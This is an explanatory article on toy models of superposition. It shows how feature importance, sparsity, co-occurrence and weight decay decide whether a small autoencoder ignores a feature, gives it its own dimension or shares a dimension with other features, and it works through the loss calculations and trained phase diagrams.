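# How importance and sparsity decide which features get their own dimension in toy models of superposition

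## Features, dimensions and the toy network

Toy models of superposition are small neural networks trained on synthetic data to study how a layer can store more properties of its input than it has dimensions. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its weights and internal activations. The best-known example comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Depending on the data, that network stores a property in its own dimension, stores it in a dimension shared with others, or doesn't store it.

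The work starts from a puzzle about neurons, the individual coordinates of a layer that has an activation function. Some neurons in trained networks respond to a single property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Many others, apparently most in large language models, respond to several unrelated properties. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Dreyer and colleagues found one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that fired strongly on lipstick and wild boars, and another that fired on hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

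A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The labels depend on what counts as one feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if each species is a separate feature.

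One proposed explanation is superposition. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but many more if they can overlap slightly. A network that assigns each feature a direction can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, if some interference between the features is acceptable. This is hard to check in a large trained network because nobody has a list of its features, but in a toy model the experimenter chooses them.

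### The network and its loss

The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is one feature. Elhage and colleagues think of the features as the activations of a larger, ideal network in which every feature has its own neuron. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The density p = 1 − S is the probability that the feature is active. In the basic experiments, all features have the same density and become active independently of one another.

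The network squeezes x through a hidden layer of m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its column W_i is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The transpose of W maps the hidden layer back to the features, which is why the autoencoder is called "tied". The bias b adds a constant to each output, so the network can output the average value of a feature it does not represent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

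Training minimises a weighted squared error, averaged over inputs:

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)^2

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. Importance is separate from density, so a rare feature can still matter a great deal when it occurs.

The experimenter sets importance and sparsity in this model, but both are unknown in a real network. A feature's importance there would be how much it lowers the loss when it is present. A reader in a forum exchange under *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* looked for work deriving such values for real models and reported finding none, though that is thin evidence. A more basic obstacle is that the features of a trained network are themselves usually unknown, and researchers have to estimate them from activations or weights (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

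### Reading W^T W

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b), so everything the trained network does depends on b and on the n-by-n matrix W^T W. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write out a single output in a way that shows what the entries mean:

x'_i = ReLU( ||W_i||^2 x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

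The first term is the signal. Its coefficient, the i-th diagonal entry of W^T W, is the squared length of column W_i. The network represents the feature fully when that length is near 1 and not at all when it is 0. The sum is interference, the part of output i that comes from other active features. Its coefficients are the off-diagonal entries in row i, and the j-th entry is nonzero exactly when columns W_i and W_j are not orthogonal.

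A feature can therefore end up in one of three states. It is ignored if its column has zero length. It is dedicated if its column has length near 1 and every off-diagonal entry in its row is zero. It is shared if its column is nonzero and some of those entries are nonzero too. To put a number on the sharing, Elhage and colleagues project all the other columns onto the direction of W_i and add up the squares. A total of 0 means that the feature has its direction to itself, while a total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate that direction as strongly as feature i does. (A refinement of this sum gives the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies.)

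The simplest case of sharing is an antipodal pair, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. With W = (1, −1), the diagonal entries of W^T W are both 1 and the off-diagonal entries are both −1.

The reason to look at W^T W instead of W is that the hidden layer has no activation function, so its coordinate axes are not special. Rotating all the columns of W together changes W but leaves W^T W and every output unchanged. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular feature directions turned by 45 degrees. Each axis then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. A mixed response along an axis is therefore not the same as superposition, and the difference matters once the hidden layer has true neurons.

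### What a linear network keeps

To see what the ReLU contributes, it helps to remove it. The network is then x' = W^T W x + b. Prieto and colleagues note that the best bias makes such a network work, in effect, on features with their averages subtracted. For independent features of equal density the expected loss becomes

L = v × [ Σ_i I_i (1 − ||W_i||^2)^2 + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)^2 ]

where v = p/3 − p^2/4 is the variance of a single feature. Elhage and colleagues reach the expression in brackets by adapting earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, and they name its two parts. The first is feature benefit: the loss falls as a column's length approaches 1. The second is interference: the loss rises whenever two columns overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative.

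Sparsity appears only in v, which multiplies the whole bracket. Lowering p from 1 to 0.001 shrinks v from about 0.083 to about 0.0003 but does not change which W is best.

We still need to show that the best W keeps the m most important features. We start with equal importances, setting every I_i to 1. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short argument for nearly the same network. The bracket equals n − Σ_k (2λ_k − λ_k^2), where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of W^T W. At most m of these are nonzero, because W has m rows, and 2λ − λ^2 is never more than 1. The bracket therefore cannot fall below n − m. The network reaches this minimum by giving m features their own dimensions and ignoring the rest, though some overlapping arrangements reach it too.

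Unequal importances break the tie. Multiplying each feature by the square root of its importance turns the weighted loss into an ordinary squared error on features whose variances are v I_i. Under that loss, linear autoencoders learn the space spanned by the top principal components, the directions along which the data vary most (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019, *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*). When the features are independent, the principal components are the features themselves, in order of importance, so the network keeps the m most important and drops the rest.

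A case with one dimension and two features, of importance 1 and 0.7, shows the size of the penalty for sharing. Dropping the second feature leaves a bracket of 0.7. An antipodal pair at full length gives 1.7, because each feature corrupts the other's output. Shortening both columns equally until each has a squared length of one half lowers the bracket to 0.85. This is the minimum for an equal-length antipodal pair, and it is still worse than dropping the second feature.

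Linear decoding has this limit even without tied weights. Shi and colleagues consider an antipodal pair of features, each either 0 or 1, with a separate linear decoder. The best such decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance at every density, while a ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it when the features are rare enough.

### The first experiment

Elhage and colleagues trained both kinds of network with n = 20 features, m = 5 hidden dimensions and importances I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature is 70% as important as the one before it. The top five features account for about 83% of the total importance. The sixth is about 17% as important as the first, and the twentieth about 0.1%.

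The linear network kept the five most important features at every sparsity. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, where every feature is active on every input. Its W^T W was close to an identity matrix for those five features and zero elsewhere. Its biases were zero for the features it kept and at the average value for those it dropped.

As sparsity rose, the ReLU network began to represent more than five features by overlapping some of them, at first in antipodal pairs. The less important features overlapped first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. As sparsity increased further, the most important features overlapped too. At high sparsity, every feature the network represented overlapped with others, some of the interference was positive, and the biases had become negative.

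The same paper includes a smaller demonstration with five features in two dimensions. On dense data, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features formed two antipodal pairs and the network left out the fifth. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. A larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9^i, produced what the paper describes as essentially a rescaled version of the 20-feature result.

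These findings are easy to reproduce. Independent researchers and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported replications in comments published alongside the paper. The replications confirm what this network does, but Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

The ReLU makes the loss harder to write down, but grouping inputs by how many features are active makes it manageable:

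L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + … + p^n L_n

Here L_k is the sum of the loss over all patterns with exactly k active features. The coefficients of the L_k terms change quickly with density. For 20 features, binomial arithmetic gives the following values.

| Density p | No feature active | Exactly one active | Two or more active | Share of non-empty inputs with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
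| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 12.2% | 27.0% | 60.8% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.7% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% | 99% |

So for sparse data the first two terms decide almost everything. L_0 is the loss on an all-zero input, where the right output is zero everywhere, and it does nothing except penalise positive biases. L_1 is where features compete. When the single active feature has the value 1, it reads

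Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(||W_i||^2 + b_i))^2 + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)^2

The two terms are again feature benefit and interference, but each now contains a ReLU. Suppose feature i is active, feature j is not, and their directions are opposite, with W_i · W_j = −1. With zero bias, the linear network outputs −1 for feature j instead of 0, which adds I_j to the loss. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, the correct output. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, which is why the first overlaps to appear are antipodal pairs.

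Positive interference increases the loss, but a negative bias can remove it when it is small. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon of unit columns have an inner product of about 0.31, so a bias of −0.31 would bring the neighbours' outputs to zero. The same bias would also lower the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69. In the pentagon solutions, Elhage and colleagues found a compromise, with a slight negative bias and columns whose lengths compensate for it.

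The error that the ReLU cannot remove comes from inputs with two or more active features. If both features in the antipodal pair fire, with values 0.8 and 0.5, the hidden value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The network then outputs 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and is wrong by 0.5 on each. An ignored feature causes an error nearly every time it fires. If features fire independently with probability p, two features that share a dimension fire together with probability p^2. As p falls, sharing a dimension therefore causes less error relative to ignoring a feature.

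The loss weights each error by the importance of the feature whose output is wrong. If the first feature in the 20-feature experiment shared a dimension with the sixth, the network would gain a feature of relative importance 0.17 but expose one of importance 1 to collisions. Neighbouring features further down the list have similar importances, so the gain from keeping the second is large relative to what collisions put at risk. This fits the order in which the overlaps appeared. The partner's density matters as well as its angle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a frequent feature collides on more inputs, so the same overlap adds more to the loss.

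## When one extra feature is ignored, shared or given its own dimension

Many features compete at once in the 20-feature experiment, which makes it hard to see how much importance and sparsity each contribute. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied a much smaller case with two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature has importance 1, and the second, which they call the "extra" feature, has importance I. Both have the same density p (unequal densities change the results and need a separate analysis).

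A phase diagram shows what happens to the extra feature at each combination of I and p. The term comes from physics, where a phase diagram shows whether water is ice, liquid or steam at each temperature and pressure.

### Two features in one dimension

There are three natural ways to fill the single row of W. With W = (1, 0), the network stores the first feature and ignores the extra one. With W = (0, 1), it ignores the first feature and gives the extra one a dedicated dimension. With W = (1, −1), the two features share the dimension in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair. Elhage and colleagues worked out the loss of each option in a notebook that accompanies their paper. The formulas below come from a separate calculation that starts from the definitions of the data and the network.

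When the network ignores a feature, its best output is the feature's average, p/2, which the bias supplies. The remaining error is the variance from the linear case, v = p/3 − p^2/4, where p/3 is the feature's average square. The network exactly reproduces the feature it keeps, so the total loss is I × v if it ignores the extra feature and v if it ignores the first.

For the antipodal pair, take the bias to be zero. The pair then errs only when both features fire, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, as in the earlier example with values of 0.8 and 0.5. For two independent uniform numbers, the chance that the smaller one exceeds t is (1 − t)^2, which gives it the probability density 2(1 − t) and the average square

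∫ 2t^2 (1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, with t running from 0 to 1.

Both features fire with probability p^2, so the pair costs p^2 (1 + I)/6.

Suppose first that I is at most 1. Ignoring the extra feature is then at least as cheap as ignoring the first, so the pair has to beat I × v. Dividing both costs by p and multiplying by 12 turns the condition into 2p(1 + I) < I(4 − 3p), which rearranges to

p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

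If I is at least 1, the pair has to beat v instead, and the condition becomes

p < 4 / (5 + 2I).

Replacing I with 1/I turns one formula into the other, because the two features differ only in importance. The boundaries meet at I = 1 and p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that density, this particular pair never gives the lowest loss, whatever the importances.

A few points on either side of the boundary show how large the differences are.

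| Density p | Importance I | Cost of ignoring the extra feature | Cost of ignoring the first feature | Cost of the pair | Cheapest outcome for the extra feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0154 | 0.0308 | 0.0025 | Shared |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0208 | 0.1042 | 0.0500 | Ignored |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1042 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 | Shared |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.4167 | 0.1042 | 0.2083 | Dedicated |

With p = 0.1 and I = 0.5, the density is well below the threshold of 0.44, and sharing a dimension gives about one-sixth of the loss from ignoring the extra feature. With p = 0.5 and I = 0.2, the density is above the threshold of 0.27, and sharing gives more than twice the loss from ignoring the extra feature, mainly because collisions now damage a feature that is five times as important as the extra one.

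The same condition gives the minimum importance at which a feature is worth storing. For I up to 1, sharing is better than ignoring the feature when I is greater than 2p/(4 − 5p), which is close to p/2 for rare features. The extra feature needs about 6% of its partner's importance at a density of 0.1, and about 0.5% at a density of 0.01.

These numbers assume that active features take uniform values, and the outcome depends on that distribution as well as on density and importance. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two equally important features that are always either 0 or 1. When both fire, they cancel and both outputs are wrong by 1, so the pair's expected loss is 2p^2. Dropping one feature and outputting zero for it gives a loss of p, so sharing is better below a density of 1/2. Shi and colleagues point out that outputting the dropped feature's average instead would reduce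 that loss to p(1 − p), which lowers the threshold to 1/3. The threshold for uniform values is higher, at 4/7, because the smaller of two active values is often close to zero, which makes collisions milder.

### Three features in two dimensions

With only one dimension, the network can give an important extra feature its own direction only by ignoring the other feature. Elhage and colleagues next gave the network two dimensions and three features. The first two features have importance 1, and the third is the extra feature. The first two can now share one dimension, leaving the other for the extra feature.

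"Toy Models of Superposition" describes each solution by the input direction that W maps to zero. If that direction is (0, 0, 1), for example, the extra feature has no effect on the hidden layer. If it is (0, 1, 1), activating the second and third features equally leaves the hidden values unchanged, so those two features form an antipodal pair.

The paper compares four such solutions. Their losses follow from the earlier calculation. A dropped feature adds its importance times v to the loss, and a pair that shares a dimension adds p^2/6 times the sum of its two importances.

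| Solution | Extra feature | Cost | p = 0.1, I = 0.5 | p = 0.1, I = 2 | p = 0.7, I = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | Ignored | I × v | 0.0154 | 0.0617 | 0.2217 |
| Drop one of the other two | Dedicated | v | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.1108 |
| Pair the extra feature with one of the others | Shared | p^2 (1 + I)/6 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.2450 |
| Pair the other two with each other | Dedicated | p^2/3 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.1633 |

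When I is above 1, dropping the extra feature gives a higher loss than dropping one of the others, and pairing it with another feature gives a higher loss than pairing the other two. Among the listed solutions, the one with the lowest loss therefore always gives the extra feature its own dimension. Density determines only what happens to the other two features. They share a dimension below p = 4/7, and the network drops one of them above it.

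When I is below 1, both comparisons reverse, and the extra feature is either shared or ignored. The boundary between those outcomes is again p = 4I/(2 + 5I), so this half of the diagram is the same as for two features in one dimension. The diagrams differ when I is above 1. With one dimension, a very important extra feature still had to share it when features were rare, because sharing gave a lower loss than ignoring the other feature. With two dimensions, the two less important features can share one, which leaves the other for the extra feature.

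Elhage and colleagues left one solution out of their theoretical diagram, in which all three features share the plane and the model ignores the direction (1, 1, 1). If the three columns have equal lengths, they form a triangle, pointing 120 degrees apart. Shi and colleagues analyse this arrangement with a ReLU decoder and no bias. Every overlap is negative, so the network recovers any single active feature exactly. But if all three features fire with the same value, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

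Its average cost is easy to find for columns of length 1 and zero bias. The error on each active feature is then the smaller of its own value and half the sum of the others. The average square of this error is 1/16 when one other feature is active and 1/6 when both others are. Adding up the cases gives

p^2 (3 + p)(2 + I) / 24.

The triangle's loss is never lower than that of the better pairing, so adding the plain triangle to the list would not change the diagram. At p = 0.1 and I = 1, for example, the triangle has a loss of 0.0039, while a pair plus a dedicated dimension has a loss of 0.0033. Elhage and colleagues say later in their paper that an equilateral triangle is the optimal strategy for three features of equal importance and sparsity. The calculation does not support this for unit columns with no bias, though unequal angles, other lengths or a bias might lower the triangle's loss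 at some densities.

### The order of overlaps in the 20-feature experiment

The total loss is the sum of the losses from each feature. When all features have the same density p, a feature of importance I_i in an antipodal pair adds I_i p^2/6, whatever its partner is. We can therefore estimate when each overlap should appear in the experiment with 20 features, five dimensions and importances of 0.7^i, if we assume that each feature either gets its own dimension, shares one in an antipodal pair or is dropped.

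On dense data, the five most important features have their own dimensions. To store the sixth, the network has to share one of those dimensions. Sharing the fifth feature's dimension does the least harm, because the fifth is the least important of the five and collisions with it add the least loss. The sixth feature is 0.7 times as important as the fifth, and setting I = 0.7 in the boundary formula gives a density of 0.51. Below that density, storing the sixth feature reduces the loss.

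The seventh feature then has to share a dimension with the fourth, which is about three times as important, and this is worthwhile only below a density of 0.37. The same reasoning gives thresholds of 0.24 for the eighth feature to share with the third, 0.14 for the ninth with the second, and 0.07 for the tenth with the first. By this estimate, the most important feature keeps its own dimension until features are active on only about 7% of inputs.

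The estimate matches the order in which features began to overlap in the trained networks, starting with the less important features and reaching the most important ones last. The exact densities are less reliable because real training also adjusts lengths and biases, and at high sparsity the network uses arrangements other than antipodal pairs.

### The trained diagrams

To check the theory, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks over a grid of importances and densities. In the two-feature version, the extra feature's importance ranged from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured each point by the length of the extra feature's column and how much it overlapped with the other column. They also tested three features in two dimensions.

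The trained diagrams show all three outcomes, roughly where the theory predicts them. At an importance of 0.1 or 10, the boundary formula for two features gives a density of 0.16, so it predicts sharing everywhere on the grid below that density. The trained diagram is blurry near the point where the three regions meet. Averaging may contribute to the blur, because if some of the nine remaining models share and others ignore the extra feature, their average is an intermediate colour that may not match any single model.

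*Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a notebook, also trains the two-feature network, adding one ingredient at a time and starting without the ReLU. With importances of 1 and 0.1, the linear network aligned W with the important feature and used the bias to output the other feature's average. That average was about 0.5 on dense data, and the bias moved towards zero at 80% sparsity. With the ReLU added and both features equally important, the network learned weights of opposite sign at 80% sparsity. On dense data, it learned a solution like the linear one.

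Both ReLU results fall on the expected side of the boundary. At p = 0.2 and I = 1, the loss is 0.013 for the pair and 0.057 for ignoring one feature. On dense data, the loss is 0.333 for the pair and 0.083 for ignoring one feature.

The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the comparison for a network with no bias, trained with weight decay, a common penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. It varies the importance of the second feature from 0 to 5 and λ from 0 to 0.1, and adds a fourth option, W = (0, 0), in which the network stores neither feature. As λ rises, the region where the features share a dimension shrinks, and the network increasingly stores one feature or none.

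The pair uses two weights of size 1, so the weight penalty adds 2λ to its loss, compared with λ for a network that stores one feature. With equal importances and no bias, the total loss is p^2/3 + 2λ for the pair and p/3 + λ for storing one feature. These figures add up the errors of the two features, as the post's code does, instead of averaging them. The pair has the lower loss only if λ is less than p(1 − p)/3, which is at most 1/12. Above that value, a pair of full-length columns doesn't have the lowest loss at any density, and unequal importances make the pair even less favorable. The strength of the weight penalty is therefore a third factor, which can remove sharing altogether even when features are rare.

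The post reports that its trained diagram was noisy and only roughly matched its theoretical one. One likely reason is that its list of solutions omits one that Tom McGrath of DeepMind found by solving the bias-free network exactly.

### Why the outcome changes abruptly

In the restricted theory, each candidate's loss is a smooth function of density, and the network's best loss at a given density is the lowest of these values. As density changes, the same candidate remains best until another candidate's loss falls below its own, and the best weights then switch to that candidate's configuration.

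For I = 0.5, the crossing is at p = 4/9, where the pair and the solution that ignores the extra feature both have a loss of 0.0494. The best loss is therefore continuous, but its slope drops from 0.222 per unit of density just below the crossing, where sharing is best, to 0.056 just above it, where ignoring is best. The extra feature's weight also jumps from −1 to 0 at the crossing.

Physicists call a transition of this kind first-order. When ice melts, the quantity the system minimises is continuous, but its slope and the arrangement of the molecules change suddenly. Elhage and colleagues confirm analytically that their theoretical model has a first-order change. They use "phase change" loosely, to mean any discontinuous change. In physics the term often refers to discontinuities that appear only as a system becomes infinitely large, whereas this one is already present with two features.

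The theoretical diagram cannot establish that the change between outcomes is discontinuous, because it compares only a handful of fixed configurations, and any switch between those is a jump. If the extra feature's column could shrink gradually from full length to zero with the loss falling all the way, comparing only the two endpoints would miss it. A grid of trained models doesn't settle the question either, because a steep but continuous change can look like a jump between neighbouring points. Settling it requires knowing the loss for every choice of weights.

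### The exact solution without a bias

McGrath calculated that loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the bias, and described the result in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He represented the chance that a feature is exactly zero as a spike of probability at zero, so that a single integral covers both zero and active values. He then replaced the ReLU with limits on the integral, since the ReLU contributes nothing where its input is negative. The integral then has a closed form, which gives the loss as a surface over the two weights W_1 and W_2.

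Many of the lowest points on these surfaces resemble the three solutions in the original list, but their weights can differ in size from the 0, 1 and −1 assumed there. McGrath also found that, as sparsity changes, the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one configuration towards another. He attributes the blurry region of the trained diagram to this. Some parts of the map therefore have gradual transitions that the fixed list could not have shown. (He also found surfaces with two separate low points, which matters for whether training finds the better one.)

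Without a bias, W = (1, 0) is never exactly optimal, which is one reason the solution can change gradually. Suppose the second weight increases from 0 to a small positive number w. The output for the extra feature now contains w x_1. This term predicts x_2 poorly, but it is positive on inputs where both features are active. To first order, it lowers the loss by I p^2 w/2, while the added error on the first feature grows only with w^2. The best second weight is therefore slightly above zero, and it can grow continuously as the importance or density changes.

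McGrath found what he calls a "confused feature" regime, which occurs when sparsity is low and both features are important. Both weights are about 1/√2, or 0.71, so the two features point the same way and the network cannot distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues had seen correlated features merge, but they replied that they had not realised independent features could merge too.

At equal importance, the cost of this solution takes only a few lines to check. The hidden value is (x_1 + x_2)/√2, and both outputs are (x_1 + x_2)/2, the average of the two features. The ReLU has no effect because this average is never negative. One output is wrong by (x_1 − x_2)/2 and the other by the same amount with the opposite sign. The expected total squared error is half the average of (x_1 − x_2)^2. For independent features with the same mean that average is 2v, so the cost is

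v = p/3 − p^2/4.

This equals the loss from ignoring one feature with the best bias. Without a bias, ignoring a feature adds p/3 to the loss, because its output has to be zero. The aligned solution reduces this by p^2/4, as much as a bias would, because both outputs have the correct average, p/2, even though neither tracks its own feature well.

The regime thus appears to compensate for the missing bias. In a network with a bias, pointing both features the same way gives the same loss as dropping one of them when importances are equal. When they are unequal, it gives a higher loss of (1 + I)v/2, compared with I × v for dropping the less important feature if I is below 1. This agrees with the earlier linear result, where several arrangements tie at equal importance. It also agrees with the dense, equal-importance linear runs in *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, which ended with W at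 different angles but about the same error.

Without a bias, the aligned solution has the lowest loss in part of the map. Its loss of (1 + I)v/2 equals the antipodal pair's loss of p^2 (1 + I)/6 at p = 4/7, whatever the value of I, because the factor 1 + I cancels. At equal importance, the pair is better below that density and the aligned solution is better above it. The weights jump from opposite signs to the same sign at this transition, which fits McGrath's observation that it appears to be discontinuous.

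The original list gives a different answer for a bias-free network. In that list, ignoring the extra feature gives a loss of I p/3, so the pair appears to have the lowest loss whenever p is below 2I/(1 + I), or at any density below 1 when importance is equal. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* uses this list when its weight penalty is zero, so it overstates how far sharing extends towards dense data. The colours in the post's trained diagram would also hide the mistake. They depend only on the absolute values of the two weights, so features pointing the same way would look much like features pointing in opposite directions, although the network can separate only the latter.

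### How far to trust the boundary with a bias

The bias also affects the boundary in the full network. The calculation that led to p = 4/7 gave the ignored feature its best bias but fixed the pair's biases at zero. A small positive bias helps the pair too, because when both features are active, the output for the larger one is too low and the bias makes up part of the shortfall. It also adds a small error when neither or only one feature is active.

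At p = 0.6 and I = 1, the simple formulas give a loss of 0.110 for ignoring a feature and 0.120 for the pair, so this point lies outside the diagram's sharing region. But giving both outputs of the pair a bias of 0.14 lowers its loss to 0.104, which is less than the loss from ignoring a feature. The true sharing region at equal importance must therefore extend somewhat above p = 4/7. For rare features the correction is tiny, because the shortfall arises only on collisions while the bias adds an error on almost every input.

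Shi and colleagues point out that the trained diagram shows which solutions training reached, while the analytical one shows which of a few selected solutions has the lowest loss. They add that neither diagram compares the best possible shared network with the best possible network that keeps its features orthogonal. Redwood Research replicated the diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions, and that some functions led to more sharing than others.

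## How often features fire, alone and together

In the diagrams so far, every feature had the same density and fired independently of the others. Words in a text vary in frequency, and some tend to appear together. For example, "Christmas" is rarer than "day" and often appears near "December". When densities differ, importance and frequency have different effects, and a common feature can get a dedicated dimension while a very important feature doesn't.

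### What a shared dimension costs

Let p_ij be the probability that features i and j fire on the same input. As long as their values are independent, each output of an antipodal pair still has an average squared error of 1/6 on those inputs and none elsewhere, so the pair costs

p_ij (I_i + I_j) / 6.

When two features share a dimension, the loss from interference scales with the sum of their importances times p_ij, the probability that both fire at once. If the features fire independently, p_ij = p_i p_j, so sharing a dimension with a rare feature can add little loss even if that feature is important.

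Suppose a network with two dimensions has to store three independent features, A, B and C. A has importance 10 and fires on 1% of inputs. B and C both have importance 1, but B fires on 30% of inputs and C on 10%.

| Arrangement | Feature with its own dimension | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A with C | B | 0.0018 |
| Pair A with B | C | 0.0055 |
| Pair B with C | A | 0.0100 |
| Drop C | A and B | 0.0308 |
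| Drop A | B and C | 0.0331 |
| Drop B | A and C | 0.0775 |

The loss is lowest when B gets its own dimension and A and C share one, although A is ten times as important. A and C fire together on only one input in a thousand, so their interference adds little to the loss, even with A's error weighted by 10. Giving A its own dimension would remove that interference, but B and C would then interfere on 3% of inputs, and the loss would be more than five times as high.

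For three independent features in two dimensions, the three pairings reduce to one comparison. If I_total is the sum of all three importances, the best pairing leaves a dimension to the feature k with the largest value of

p_k / (I_total − I_k).

This ratio is 0.005 for A, 0.027 for B and 0.009 for C. Raising A's importance leaves its own ratio unchanged and lowers the other two. A gets the dedicated dimension only when its importance exceeds 59. Ranking features by importance times density would give a different answer. When A's importance is 40, its product is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, but pairing A with C still gives the lowest loss.

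Frequency matters less to whether a rare feature is worth storing at all. If feature j already has a dimension, putting feature i opposite it is better than dropping i when

2 p_j (I_i + I_j) < I_i (4 − 3p_i).

With equal densities and I_j = 1, this is the boundary from the phase diagram. The density of i barely affects the boundary, because making i rarer reduces the benefit of storing it and its collisions with its partner about equally. If a rare feature has a tenth of its partner's importance, storing it is worthwhile as long as the partner fires on less than about 18% of inputs, whether the rare feature fires once in a hundred inputs or once in a million.

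These comparisons assume columns of length 1 and no bias for the pair, so the exact thresholds would shift in a trained network. Frequent features also have an advantage in a theory of much wider layers. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) concludes that a more frequent feature occupies more dimensions and receives less noise from the others.

### Changing the density of one feature

Elhage and colleagues tested unequal densities with five features, each of importance 1, in two dimensions. When every feature had a density of 0.05, their columns formed a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed the density of only one feature.

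The other four columns gradually moved away from the column of one of the five features as that feature fired more often, and towards it as the feature fired less often. When the feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon suddenly collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's column shrank to zero.

The loss curves of the two arrangements cross there, so the change is first-order, like the one in the phase diagram. Training in two dimensions often ended in the wrong arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues fitted each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss.

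The network can drop a feature for being rare, even though a feature's own density hardly affected whether it was put in a pair. This is because in a pentagon, any active feature causes positive interference at its neighbours, even when the fifth feature doesn't fire. Two antipodal pairs avoid this interference, so dropping the fifth feature improves the outputs on many inputs where it doesn't fire, and the loss from dropping it shrinks as it becomes rarer. By the earlier formulas, the total loss for two pairs and a dropped fifth feature is about 0.018 when all five densities are 0.05, but only 0.008 when the fifth density is 0.02.

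### Uneven densities across all features

In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jain (2024) varied the density of every feature at once. The main experiment again used five features and two dimensions, with eight random seeds for each of four scenarios. A larger version used 80 features and 20 dimensions.

For the larger networks, Jain reports the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Squaring that number gives a rough count of the stored features, because each stored feature has a column of length near 1.

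| Scenario | Result with 5 features | Approximate number stored out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| More important features fire more often | Important features dedicated, less important ones shared | 25 |
| More important features fire less often | All stored features shared | 44 |
| Random densities | Some dedicated, some shared | 33 |
| Equal importance, different densities | Most frequent features dropped, nearly all others shared | 41 |
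| Same density for all | Not one of the four scenarios | 57 |

The first two rows are consistent with the loss expected when a pair of features shares a dimension. When the important features are also frequent, sharing makes them collide often, and each collision adds a lot of loss. When they are rare, sharing adds little. Jain suggests that importance contributes more than sparsity to whether a feature gets its own dimension, but reversing the order of the densities was enough to remove every dedicated dimension.

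The five-feature networks did not store all five features in any of the four scenarios. Jain asks whether uneven sparsity always makes the network lose some features. The experiment can't settle this, because the post does not report keeping the average density the same across scenarios. A lower count might come from features firing more often overall rather than from uneven sparsity.

Jain had not expected the network to drop its most frequent features, as it did in the fourth row. The commenter Jake Ward guessed that features present on nearly every input end up in the bias, so that the network always predicts them. Jain objected that the effect appeared only when importances were equal. Another commenter suggested that dense features take up space that several sparser ones could use. Neither commenter tested their explanation.

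A small calculation supports both guesses. In it, three equally important features compete for one dimension. One is always active, and the other two each fire on 30% of inputs.

Dropping the constant feature adds only 0.083 to the loss, because the bias supplies its average. The two rarer features can then share the dimension, which adds 0.030, for a total of 0.113. Keeping the constant feature and dropping the other two gives a loss of 0.155. Keeping the constant feature becomes the better option once it is more than 1.5 times as important as the others, which may be why Jain did not see the effect when the most frequent features were also the most important.

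### Features that fire together

The loss for a pair of features can be calculated whether or not they fire independently. Two features with the same densities as before can fire together more or less often than they would by chance. To isolate this effect, we can give both features density p and importance 1, and compare three ways of using a single dimension.

Storing two features as an antipodal pair gives an expected squared error of p_ij/3, where p_ij is the probability that both fire. Dropping one feature gives p/3 − p^2/4, where p is the probability that each feature fires, regardless of how often they fire together. McGrath's bias-free solution, W = (1/√2, 1/√2), instead makes each output the average of the two inputs. Its total squared error averages 1/6 when only one feature fires and 1/12 when both do. Weighting these errors by the probability of each case gives p/3 − p_ij/4.

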